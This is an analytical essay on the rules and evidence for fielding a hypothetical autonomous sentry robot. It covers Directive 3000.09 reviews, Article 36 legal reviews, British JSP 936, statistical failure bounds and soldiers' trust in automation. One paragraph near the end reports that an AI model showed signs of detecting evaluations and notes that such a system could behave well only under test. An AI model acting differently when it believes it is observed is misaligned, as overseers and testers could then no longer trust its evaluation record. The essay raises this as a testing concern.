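If the sentry's army is American, its main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must leave the people in charge room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". The belief that it requires one is a common misunderstanding, which CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* tried to correct before the revision. Basumallik, Jumper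 and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, and the weapon could then operate by itself.

### Tests without a pass mark

The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must work against enemies who adapt, and it must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. A loaded sentry that chased a thief out of the gate and down the street would fail the requirement to stay within the intended area, even if it had identified the thief correctly.

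If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data to correct bad behaviour. This is useful in war, but each quick repair produces a version with almost no test record. After the first operational test, testers must therefore check that further changes haven't damaged critical safety features.

None of these requirements specifies an acceptable failure rate. Programmes must "minimize" failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. One under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains no figures, so an army that complied with all of it would still have to decide what failure rate to tolerate.

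The 2012 version of the directive called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In 2023 the department changed this to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work. Even 3,000 clean patrols would leave an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the sentry's failure rate. But officials don't have to state how confident they are, so the managers of a rushed programme could call 30 clean patrols sufficient. Officials could prevent this by writing down a bound and a confidence level before testing starts. The drafters also left "to ensure" in the directive's section on testing, so the change may matter less than it seems.

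### Senior reviews and exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design.

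At the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check, for example, whether the design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. At the second, they need results from tests under realistic conditions. Operators must also have suitable training, and someone must be watching for changes in where and how soldiers use the weapon.

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior reviews:

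- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, also only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that stops an engine.

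Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. The exemptions depend on the weapon's purpose and targets, which are a poor guide to the stakes. A supervised counter-drone gun at a home base would probably be exempt, even though it could shoot down a rescue helicopter. So would a Phalanx defending an American warship, although guns of that type caused the accidents of 1989 and 1996.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Under a law described by Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and give the waiver's reason and likely duration. Congress also gets yearly reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. Outsiders have had little other information about the reviews. When the revised directive came out, Breaking Defense (2023) couldn't establish whether any weapon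 had ever been through the senior review.

### The sentry with and without its gun

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". With a harmless training laser in place of its gun, the sentry seems to fit both descriptions, so the depot patrol probably doesn't need the three officials' approval.

This exclusion is of limited help to the army, because the directive also covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons, and the army is designing one. Removing the gun for a few months doesn't change the programme's purpose. The robot is on version 14 of its software, so the programme has probably entered formal development. If it has, the army should already have the first approval. The patrols also test the targeting software, which picks out real people and fires the laser at them, so it would be sensible to treat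 the patrols as weapon tests and follow the directive's testing rules.

The directive doesn't define "unarmed", and someone could argue that a robot with a gun mount and working targeting software doesn't count as unarmed. The army needn't settle this by itself, because the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises on whether a particular system needs senior review.

It is also unclear whether a trial mission counts as fielding. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "(rather than testing, exercises, or experiments)", and calling the weapon a prototype makes no difference. A low-stakes mission is a real military task, which seems like operational use, but the army also runs it to learn, as it would an experiment.

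One way to decide whether the patrols are an experiment or operational work is to ask whether the depot would be less secure without the robot. If the human guards keep up their usual rounds, the depot would be just as secure, and the patrols look like an experiment. If the commander reduced the number of guards because the robot was performing well, the robot would be doing operational work. The distinction has little effect on the senior reviews for an unarmed robot, because those reviews apply only to weapons.

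A drone boat guarding a closed naval zone with a live gun is doing a real job, so the mission would probably count as fielding. Unless an exemption applied, the navy would have to show the senior officials that testing was complete, operators were trained and procedures were settled. An unfinished weapon will seldom meet those requirements. This narrows Roff and Danks's proposal considerably. American soldiers can get used to an unfinished weapon on unarmed missions or in exercises, but an armed low-stakes mission generally needs the same approval as combat.

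| What the army wants to do with the sentry | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Start formal development of the armed version | Yes, the first approval |
| Patrol the depot with a training laser | Probably none for the patrol itself |
| Fire live rounds on a closed range | No second approval, because this is testing |
| Patrol with a loaded gun while a guard selects each target | Probably, unless engineers remove the autonomous mode |
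| Patrol with a loaded gun and select its own targets | Yes, the second approval |

The army would still need the second approval after 500 clean patrols without a gun, because a later version can rely on an earlier senior approval but not on a good safety record. The finished sentry would shoot at people, so the exemptions for weapons that attack equipment don't apply. Commanders also need specific approval to modify a weapon to operate outside the exemptions, so the depot's commander couldn't have the gun refitted and loaded for a week of busy nights without that approval.

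Having a guard select each target may not exempt a weapon from the review. The exemption covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, so a switch that turns the mode off may not be enough. A flow chart in the same directive is looser and requires only that the army intend to use the weapon solely as a semi-autonomous one. The strict reading is safer because a lock on the autonomous mode can be released by accident, as a mistaken message did on the drone boats in California after their crews had turned the mode off.

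The officials must review a weapon again if its software, mission, setting, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. Moving the armed sentry from a depot to a contested border would surely qualify. Weekly updates are harder to judge, because fifty of them could produce a very different robot even if no single one is substantial.

Even if the unarmed patrol doesn't need senior review, somebody still has to accept its safety risk under MIL-STD-882E. In Pentagon programmes, the programme manager can usually accept a medium risk, while a serious one goes to the executive above and a high one to the service's acquisition chief. The sentry's rating depends on the period engineers count over, so the choice of period also determines who must accept the risk. The trial is for 500 patrols, or one year, so counting by the year is fairest. That makes the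 risk serious and sends the decision to the executive above the programme manager.

### The overdue update

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). As of early December, no reliable public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the latest version outsiders can check is from 2023. An officer planning a patrol should ask the Pentagon whether the 2023 text still applies.

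The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) wrote that an enemy might cause such an incident on purpose to get an allied country to restrict American forces' use of its bases.

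People have also called for new definitions, but the public proposals come from outside the Pentagon. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover an unarmed scout whose reports go to armed soldiers. It currently excludes such a scout as an unarmed platform, even though the scout can get people killed, as the deaf shopkeeper's case showed. In Congress, a House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

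In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on defence policy at the Pentagon, argue that the usual debate starts from the wrong question. They think people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, since autonomy is a matter of degree. This describes the machines better, but a rule that sends some weapons to senior officials and exempts others still needs a dividing line, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

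A Senate committee's draft of the bill would write the existing review process into law, making it harder for a defense secretary to abandon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

### The duty to review new weapons

Many other countries are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies in peacetime too. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia.

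The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Some lawyers argue that every state has to review its weapons, because it can't obey the law of war without knowing whether they are lawful. Others don't accept that this creates a separate duty for states outside the protocol.

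Article 36 covers prototypes, because it applies to the study and development of weapons as well as their purchase. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) recommends a review at the design stage, further reviews as engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case one before the state signs a production contract. If the sentry's country was a member of the protocol, the army's lawyers should have started work before the first depot patrol, because the armed version was already in development. The patrol wouldn't need its own review, because a robot with a training laser isn't a new weapon.

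A legal review doesn't establish that the patrol is safe. The lawyers ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at lawful targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, so they could find the armed sentry lawful even though it might crush a worker against a truck. But the patrols could give the lawyers useful evidence. If the software fired its laser at a dozen warehouse workers in the first hundred patrols, the lawyers would have strong reason to doubt that the armed version could tell civilians from attackers.

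States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely check them. Governments may eventually agree on more specific rules. At a UN arms conference in November 2026, they decided to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether these would be binding, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

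### Britain's rules for military AI

Removing the gun would make less difference if the army were British. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to military AI whether or not it controls a weapon, so it would cover the sentry's software from the start.

Under JSP 936, each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. A project team assesses its system's ethical risks and keeps the assessment up to date. For the sentry, the risks might include guards not understanding what the robot will do, or workers being used as practice targets without their agreement. Projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval, and the most serious can go to the top of the ministry.

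Naming one officer makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else was checking. But the officer works for an organisation that may want the robot, so they can't replace an outside reviewer. The army would also still need a safety case, because an ethical risk rating doesn't measure how often the sentry injures people. A team could write a thoughtful assessment of the sentry without ever measuring how far it travels before it stops.

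### Whether approval costs lives

Officials who defend the American review think it makes weapons safer without keeping them from soldiers. According to GovCon Wire, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, said the update would help the country lead in both safety and new systems. The update might also speed up development. Lawfare reported that some defence leaders had seen the vague 2012 procedure as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer version was meant to give project managers "a green light", because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy.

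Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the new design and review requirements but objected that the department still allowed waivers and left key terms ambiguous. The sentry example supports the complaint about ambiguity, since much depends on what "unarmed" and "substantially" mean. The duty to notify Congress partly addresses the complaint about waivers, although the notice may arrive a month after the waiver.

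Hegseth complains that approval takes too long. In a January 2026 memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In October, he ordered faster work on counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, he issued a corrected version of guidance on buying and fielding them (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

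This argument can be right. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save ten soldiers a year at a base under attack. If the army spent six more months testing it, about five soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved. If there is a 10% chance that the tests would find a fault that would otherwise bring down a helicopter and kill the 12 people aboard, testing would save 1.2 lives on average, and the army shouldn't wait. If the chance is 50%, testing would save six lives on average, and the army should wait. But nobody has a good estimate of that chance before testing, and an official under pressure to deliver the gun will be inclined to guess low.

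The same argument does not justify rushing the sentry. Its first patrols add no protection because the human guards stay on duty, so another week of braking trials delays learning by a week without causing any deaths.

### Who checks the testers

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, independently checks whether weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Pentagon could lose critical independent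 oversight.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Some of the remaining staff had more programmes to follow, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

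The office's oversight is thinnest for programmes that use a fast-track route to get prototypes to soldiers. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, Military Times (2026) reported, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require this oversight. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

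Even after the cuts, Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing whether or not a weapon is on the office's list, and the armed services have their own testers. But these testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, so they may find it harder to report bad news.

Testing could move even closer to the people who want the weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start operating by October 2027, to build up uncrewed forces rapidly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill, as summarised by PolicyRisk, would make the head of a similar command the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems. That commander would know the machines well and could test them quickly, but would also be judging weapons that the command was under pressure to deliver.

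A small programme like the sentry might not have been on the test office's list even before the cuts. The outside reviewer in the army's procedure may therefore be the only independent check. That reviewer could come from another service's test organisation or a civilian laboratory. The sentry's programme manager shouldn't fund the review, because he or she could then end the review after a bad result.

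## What a good record on low-stakes missions justifies

Suppose the sentry robot has patrolled the depot for two years and completed 1,000 clean patrols, with no software update to restart the count. Its programme manager proposes loading the gun, arguing that the army can let the robot do more because it has done well here.

People often reason this way about each other, and they are usually right. A guard who has checked passes carefully for two years is a sensible choice for a post with a rifle. But the manager's argument assumes that the new job needs the same skills, that the surroundings are similar, that no enemy has adapted to the robot, and that the robot will behave the same way when more is at stake. The robot could complete 1,000 clean patrols even if all four assumptions were false.

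### Twenty encounters in a thousand patrols

The robot can follow a fence by finding a clear path and stopping for anything in the way, but it has to work out who somebody is and what they are doing before it can decide whether to shoot. A robot can follow a fence perfectly without being able to tell a burglar from a warehouse worker, since it should stop for both.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how much control humans should keep over such weapons, similarly distinguishes two American mistakes. In 1999, a bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a known building that couldn't move, so there should have been little uncertainty. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort, fighter pilots misidentified two American helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down. The article treats decisions like the pilots' as beyond autonomous weapons for now. Even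 if a weapon had hit a thousand known buildings correctly, that would be almost no evidence about whether it could identify a helicopter.

On most of its 1,000 patrols, the sentry met nobody it could have mistaken for an intruder. Suppose it met such a person on only 20. One was a driver climbing over a barrier to fetch a dropped phone, and another was a mechanic in a dark coat carrying a crowbar. The robot held its fire all 20 times, so its training laser never hit anyone harmless.

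The same calculation as for clean patrols gives a 95% upper bound on p, the robot's chance of misidentifying someone in an encounter like this:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the robot could be wrong in about 14% of encounters and still have a 5% chance of this record. (The shortcut 3/n gives 15% because it slightly overestimates the bound when n is small.) The bound on hazardous faults, which uses all 1,000 patrols, is only 0.3%.

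The other 980 patrols can't reduce the 14%, because they gave the robot no opportunity to make this mistake. Similarly, a lifeguard who has worked 1,000 days without a drowning has only 20 days of relevant experience if the pool was empty on the other 980.

At ten encounters a year, an armed robot that was wrong 14% of the time would shoot at someone harmless more than once a year. The robot may be far better than that, but its record is too short to show it.

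Soldiers would want stronger evidence. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked soldiers, mostly American, what they would require of autonomous weapons. In written answers, the soldiers wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and some wanted 100%. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) quotes a senior officer who wanted more than 95% from a weapon that strikes without a human to hold accountable. The sentry's 20 encounters support a figure of only 86%.

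| Accuracy to demonstrate | Encounters needed without a mistake | Time needed at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 years |
| 95% | 59 | 6 years |
| 99% | 299 | 30 years |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | 300 years |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | 30,000 years |

The soldiers' figures are also too low for a depot. With ten encounters a year, a robot with 95% accuracy would shoot at a harmless person about once every two years. No number of encounters can demonstrate 100% accuracy. If the army held the armed robot to the same limit as the patrols, a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury per year, the robot could make only one mistake in 100,000 encounters, which is the last row of the table.

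Even 20 may be an overcount. If 12 of the encounters were with the mechanic with the crowbar, always in the same coat, the robot has met only nine different people, and the bound rises to 28%. It has also met no intruders, so the army has no evidence about whether it would recognise one or stop shooting if one surrendered.

### Where better evidence could come from

Encounters are scarce because officers choose low-stakes missions on which difficult decisions seldom come up, and then add safeguards that make such decisions rarer still. Locking the gates, for example, keeps out most of the people the robot could learn to tell apart from intruders. Extending the trial would lower the bound very slowly. After two more years and 20 more correct decisions, it would still be 7%.

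Staged encounters are much faster. On the test range, volunteers could approach the robot 60 times a night, which would give 3,000 encounters in 50 nights. The army would need perhaps a hundred volunteers of different ages and builds, because five people would mostly repeat the same few tests. It should also give them goals instead of scripts. Someone told to fetch a phone from the far side of the fence before the guard comes back will move more like a real trespasser than someone told to "act suspiciously".

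Volunteers in a test know that the robot can't hurt them. A person pretending to surrender raises both hands and stands still, while a terrified person may run, fall over or reach into a pocket for an identity card. Testers can't reproduce that fear, though they can ask people who have been in such situations to help design the encounters.

Another source is real people whom human guards are already judging. The army could put the sentry's camera and software at a busy gate, without the robot, and record whom the software would have shot. In their report for BABL AI, the ethicists Jovana Davidovic and Milton Regan recommend this kind of "shadow testing". They also prefer real-world data to simulated data when the risks are especially high. A gate with 200 visitors a day would provide 3,000 decisions in about two weeks. But most visitors would walk up to a lit barrier holding a pass, so easy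 cases would far outnumber difficult ones. The engineers would have to count the difficult ones separately, as with the 20 encounters.

### New places and new enemies

A second depot that looks just like the first to a person may look quite different to a camera. Davidovic and Regan point out that object-recognition software may work well in one region or climate and badly in another, for reasons nobody expected. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. This makes it hard to decide what counts as a new place. A commander would probably retest the robot before sending it to the Arctic, but might not think to retest it for a second depot that has orange lamps instead of white ones.

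One cheap check is to record a few weeks of video at the second depot and run the robot's software on it. If the software loses track of people more often than it did at the first depot, the old record doesn't apply. If it performs equally well, the army has some reason to think the two depots are alike, though only under the conditions in the video.

Loading the gun can change how people behave around the robot, even if it never leaves the first depot. Workers who walked past it for two years may hurry away once it is armed, and at night a worker running from it looks a lot like an intruder. The robot would then meet difficult cases more often than it did on its unarmed patrols.

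An enemy is a bigger problem because enemies can choose how they approach. Suppose the software ignores anyone carrying a large box, and 1 person in 100 near the fence carries one. There is about an 82% chance that nobody in 20 encounters will be carrying a box, so the fault won't appear. A thief who discovers the fault will carry a box every time, so the robot's failure rate against that thief goes from 1% to 100%, with no change to the software.

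The trial also helps the enemy prepare. An observer outside the fence can watch hundreds of patrols and learn where the robot slows down and what makes it stop. One officer in Lushenko's survey worried that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it. If an enemy has been watching, a long record can therefore be weaker evidence than a short one of how the robot will perform against that enemy.

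To learn how well the robot would hold up against an enemy, the army has to pay people to act like one. It could give these testers the robot's manuals, three months to watch it, and a bonus for every new way they find to fool it. If skilled testers find nothing, that is far better evidence than another thousand quiet nights, although a foreign intelligence service may have more time and money than they do.

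### When the gun is real

Machines have an advantage over people here because fear doesn't affect their software. A recruit who shoots well on a range may freeze under fire. If the engineers have stopped changing the sentry's software, the same camera image should lead to the same command whether the robot carries a laser or a gun.

Adding a gun may change both the machine and its camera images. The extra weight means the braking tests no longer apply, and recoil can shake the camera just as the software is determining whether to fire again. The program that controls live ammunition may never have run during the depot patrols.

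Equipment can also break down in more realistic tests, as an American army laboratory found. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at which soldiers used drones that dropped training rounds and a four-legged robot with a gun. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot malfunctioned too, so only four of the six soldiers using it managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

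Weapons directed by large AI models may have another weakness, because some of these models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting evaluations. If the sentry ran on a model that could tell a training laser from a gun, its good behaviour with the laser would be weaker evidence of how it would behave with the gun.

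How far the record helps therefore depends on the next step.

| Proposed next step | What the 1,000 patrols contribute | What the army still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 more patrols under the same limits | Nearly all the evidence | A check that the equipment and people's habits haven't changed |
| Patrols at a second depot | Evidence about the motors, brakes and independent stop | Clean patrols on the new route |
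| Alarms sent straight to armed soldiers | 20 relevant encounters | Staged encounters, and tests of how the soldiers respond |
| A loaded gun, with a guard selecting each target | Evidence about driving | Live-fire tests, and tests of the guard's decisions |
| A loaded gun, with the robot selecting targets | Evidence about driving and 20 relevant encounters | Thousands of staged encounters, a hostile test team and live-fire tests |

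The programme manager's proposal is in the last row, where the record is least helpful. The record is good evidence for the first row, so it is still useful to an army that wants a robot to follow a fence.

### Trust or familiarity

The patrols might also have succeeded by teaching the guards when to rely on the robot. Roff and Danks suggested low-stakes missions for this purpose. Military researchers call trust "calibrated" when people rely on a system about as much as its performance in that setting warrants. A guard who has merely got used to the robot may feel just as confident as one whose trust is calibrated, but the difference matters when the robot is about to do something it does badly.

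A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If this applies to sentries, a long run of patrols without problems will make the guards worse at noticing the rare patrol that goes wrong.

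The safeguards can also mislead the guards. Suppose the software drives the robot at a worker three times in two years and the independent stop halts it each time. The guards see a robot that always stops for people, and they credit the software when a simple scanner stopped it. According to RUSI's paper, trust requires some risk of being let down. On that view, the guards have had little chance to trust the software, because the stop protected them from it. The army should at least show them the log of every fault the stop caught.

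Researchers have measured soldiers' trust in several ways, though none of them has shown what two years of patrols would do to it.

Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a hypothetical new AI-enabled technology that the army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. This produced more than 800 ratings, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

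Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were highest. Using a fully autonomous machine for strikes reduced trust by 0.12. Trust differed little between machines that operated on the ground, in the air and in space.

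These results suggest that experienced officers wouldn't automatically transfer their trust from an unarmed sentry to an armed one. But the officers were reacting to a paragraph about a machine they had never used. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey doesn't show how trust changes over time, which is what the patrols are supposed to affect. The officers were also a convenience sample and don't represent the whole military.

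The guards at the depot will probably be younger than the senior officers. In a follow-up survey of nearly 500 officer cadets, which Lushenko described for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. An army therefore might not be able to rely on its guards to refuse a dangerous robot.

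**Soldiers using real and simulated ones.** The Army laboratory's research gets closer to the depot. Its team collected measures of trust from 114 soldiers at six events:

- 13 took part in a tabletop war game;
- 10 watched demonstrations of four drones;
- 26 used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment;
- 18 took part in mock battles with simulated munitions over three weeks;
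- 23 tested a network of new sensors and weapons;
- 24 took part in the event at which the machines broke down.

The researchers attached recorders and body cameras to soldiers and built the virtual environment from the terrain and mistakes they had seen in the earlier events. These methods let them compare what soldiers say about a machine with how they use it. At the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon answered questions before training, after training, and after exercises of two sizes, so the researchers could track how their trust changed.

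Measuring trust proved difficult. The team's statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups. One concerned whether the machine followed the plan, another its dangers, and a third how it compared with a soldier, but the fourth made little sense. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing. They were still analysing the data when they published in 2025, and they didn't report whether the soldiers' trust matched the machines' performance. A depot commander therefore doesn't yet have a reliable questionnaire to show that the guards' trust is calibrated.

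Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour instead of asking about trust. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

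In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer, so this doesn't prove they distrusted the AI.

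The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it usually would be. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so an adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. Guards who hear about 1,000 clean patrols could make the same mistake and rely on the robot more when it reports an intruder, even though 980 of those patrols didn't test such reports.

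There is much less evidence from the field. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira wrote for the Modern War Institute about a study in which 357 West Point cadets took a four-legged robot called Spot on a training exercise. About three in four had never trained with a robot. Some platoons on a raid ignored it, but others sent it ahead to scout and came to rely on it by the end. On another mission, cadets had to walk a long way through thick woods to attack a vehicle. They were enthusiastic at first, but found Spot loud, slow and clumsy, and abandoned it.

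The cadets' trust followed Spot's performance, which is encouraging. But it also depended heavily on the mission, so trust learned on the raid would have been misplaced in the woods. Spot also wasn't acting autonomously, because a hidden researcher steered it by remote control while the cadets gave it spoken orders. The cadets had learned to rely on human judgement that they mistook for the robot's. Nobody would be secretly controlling the sentry at the depot, but the guards could be just as wrong about why it behaves well.

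Early contact with an unfinished weapon can also discourage soldiers from trusting it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that crews often reached qualifying scores in a gunnery exercise, yet had only low to moderate trust in their vehicles. They did many tasks by hand despite substantial training, possibly because the technology was new to them and at an early stage of development. Government Executive described an inconclusive Marine experiment on whether practising with a virtual robot builds trust in the real one. Christian Fitzpatrick, a researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, told the U.S. Marine Corps that Marines would trust uncrewed systems more if they were involved in development from the start. That may be true, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

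The army could test its guards by showing each of them videos of 40 situations from the range, pausing each video before the robot reacts, and asking what the robot will do next. If the robot behaved well in 36 of them, a guard who always answered "it will stop" would score 90% without knowing anything about its weaknesses. The test should therefore include 20 successes and 20 failures, so that this guard would score only 50%. A guard who scores 35 out of 40 has learned to predict many of the robot's failures, which familiarity alone doesn't teach. Soldiers seem to want this sort of knowledge. Those surveyed by Mezzacappa and colleagues asked for failure rates from similar missions, direct experience in adverse conditions, and test results from outsiders with no stake in the outcome.

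### How a small mission grows

Some critics would object to the patrols even if the guards trusted the sentry exactly as much as its reliability warranted. They worry that harmless uses make armed ones seem normal, and that the mission will expand without anyone deciding that it should. After walking past the sentry for two years, people may see adding a gun as a minor change.

The West Point cadets' most common question at the landing zone was how much Spot could carry, because their first thought was to mount a weapon on it, which the manufacturer forbids. This suggests that soldiers won't need much encouragement to think of arming a robot. The study doesn't show that familiarity gave the cadets the idea, since they had only just encountered Spot.

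A mission can also become much riskier through steps that each look reasonable. The depot extends the route to the lorry park, then raises the speed a little to finish before dawn. After a quiet winter, the commander moves one of the human guards elsewhere. Later, a night officer starts sending the robot's alarms straight to the armed patrol, because checking the pictures takes time and foxes cause nearly all of the alarms. If ten such steps each raise the risk by 20%, the risk ends up about six times as high. An officer may approve every step even if they would never have approved a sixfold increase at once.

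The obvious reply is that the army can require a new approval for each step. Davidovic and Regan propose clear rules for which changes to a weapon's use, setting or training data require new tests, and which tests. A new tyre might need a braking test, while a new kind of target would need a full evaluation. The written claim in the depot's assurance case already specifies the route, speed and payload, and a stop rule suspends the patrols if any of these change.

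This reply works against the sixfold increase only if reviewers compare each proposal with the original mission. If they compare it with last month's, they will see a 20% rise every time. They also need to look for changes that nobody proposed, such as guards becoming less attentive or workers walking closer to the robot. An approval that expires after 500 patrols helps because someone then has to measure these things again, even if everyone at the depot believes nothing has changed.

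Approval rules are less effective against the feeling that armed robots are normal, because the reviewers may come to share it. The army could reduce this risk by bringing in a reviewer who hasn't spent two years around the robot and having them ask first whether the depot needs an armed robot at all. A critic who thinks machines should never decide to kill people will still see the patrols as a step in the wrong direction. That is an objection to the whole programme, and no approval procedure can resolve it.

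### Premature deployment

Davidovic and Regan argue more broadly that, to prepare for war justly, a state should prepare in ways that make it less likely to start an unjust war or to fight unjustly. Deploying AI weapons too early makes both more likely. Poorly tested weapons can kill innocent people, and an accident can look like a deliberate attack and start a conflict. Other states may also feel threatened and rush out their own weapons with even less testing.

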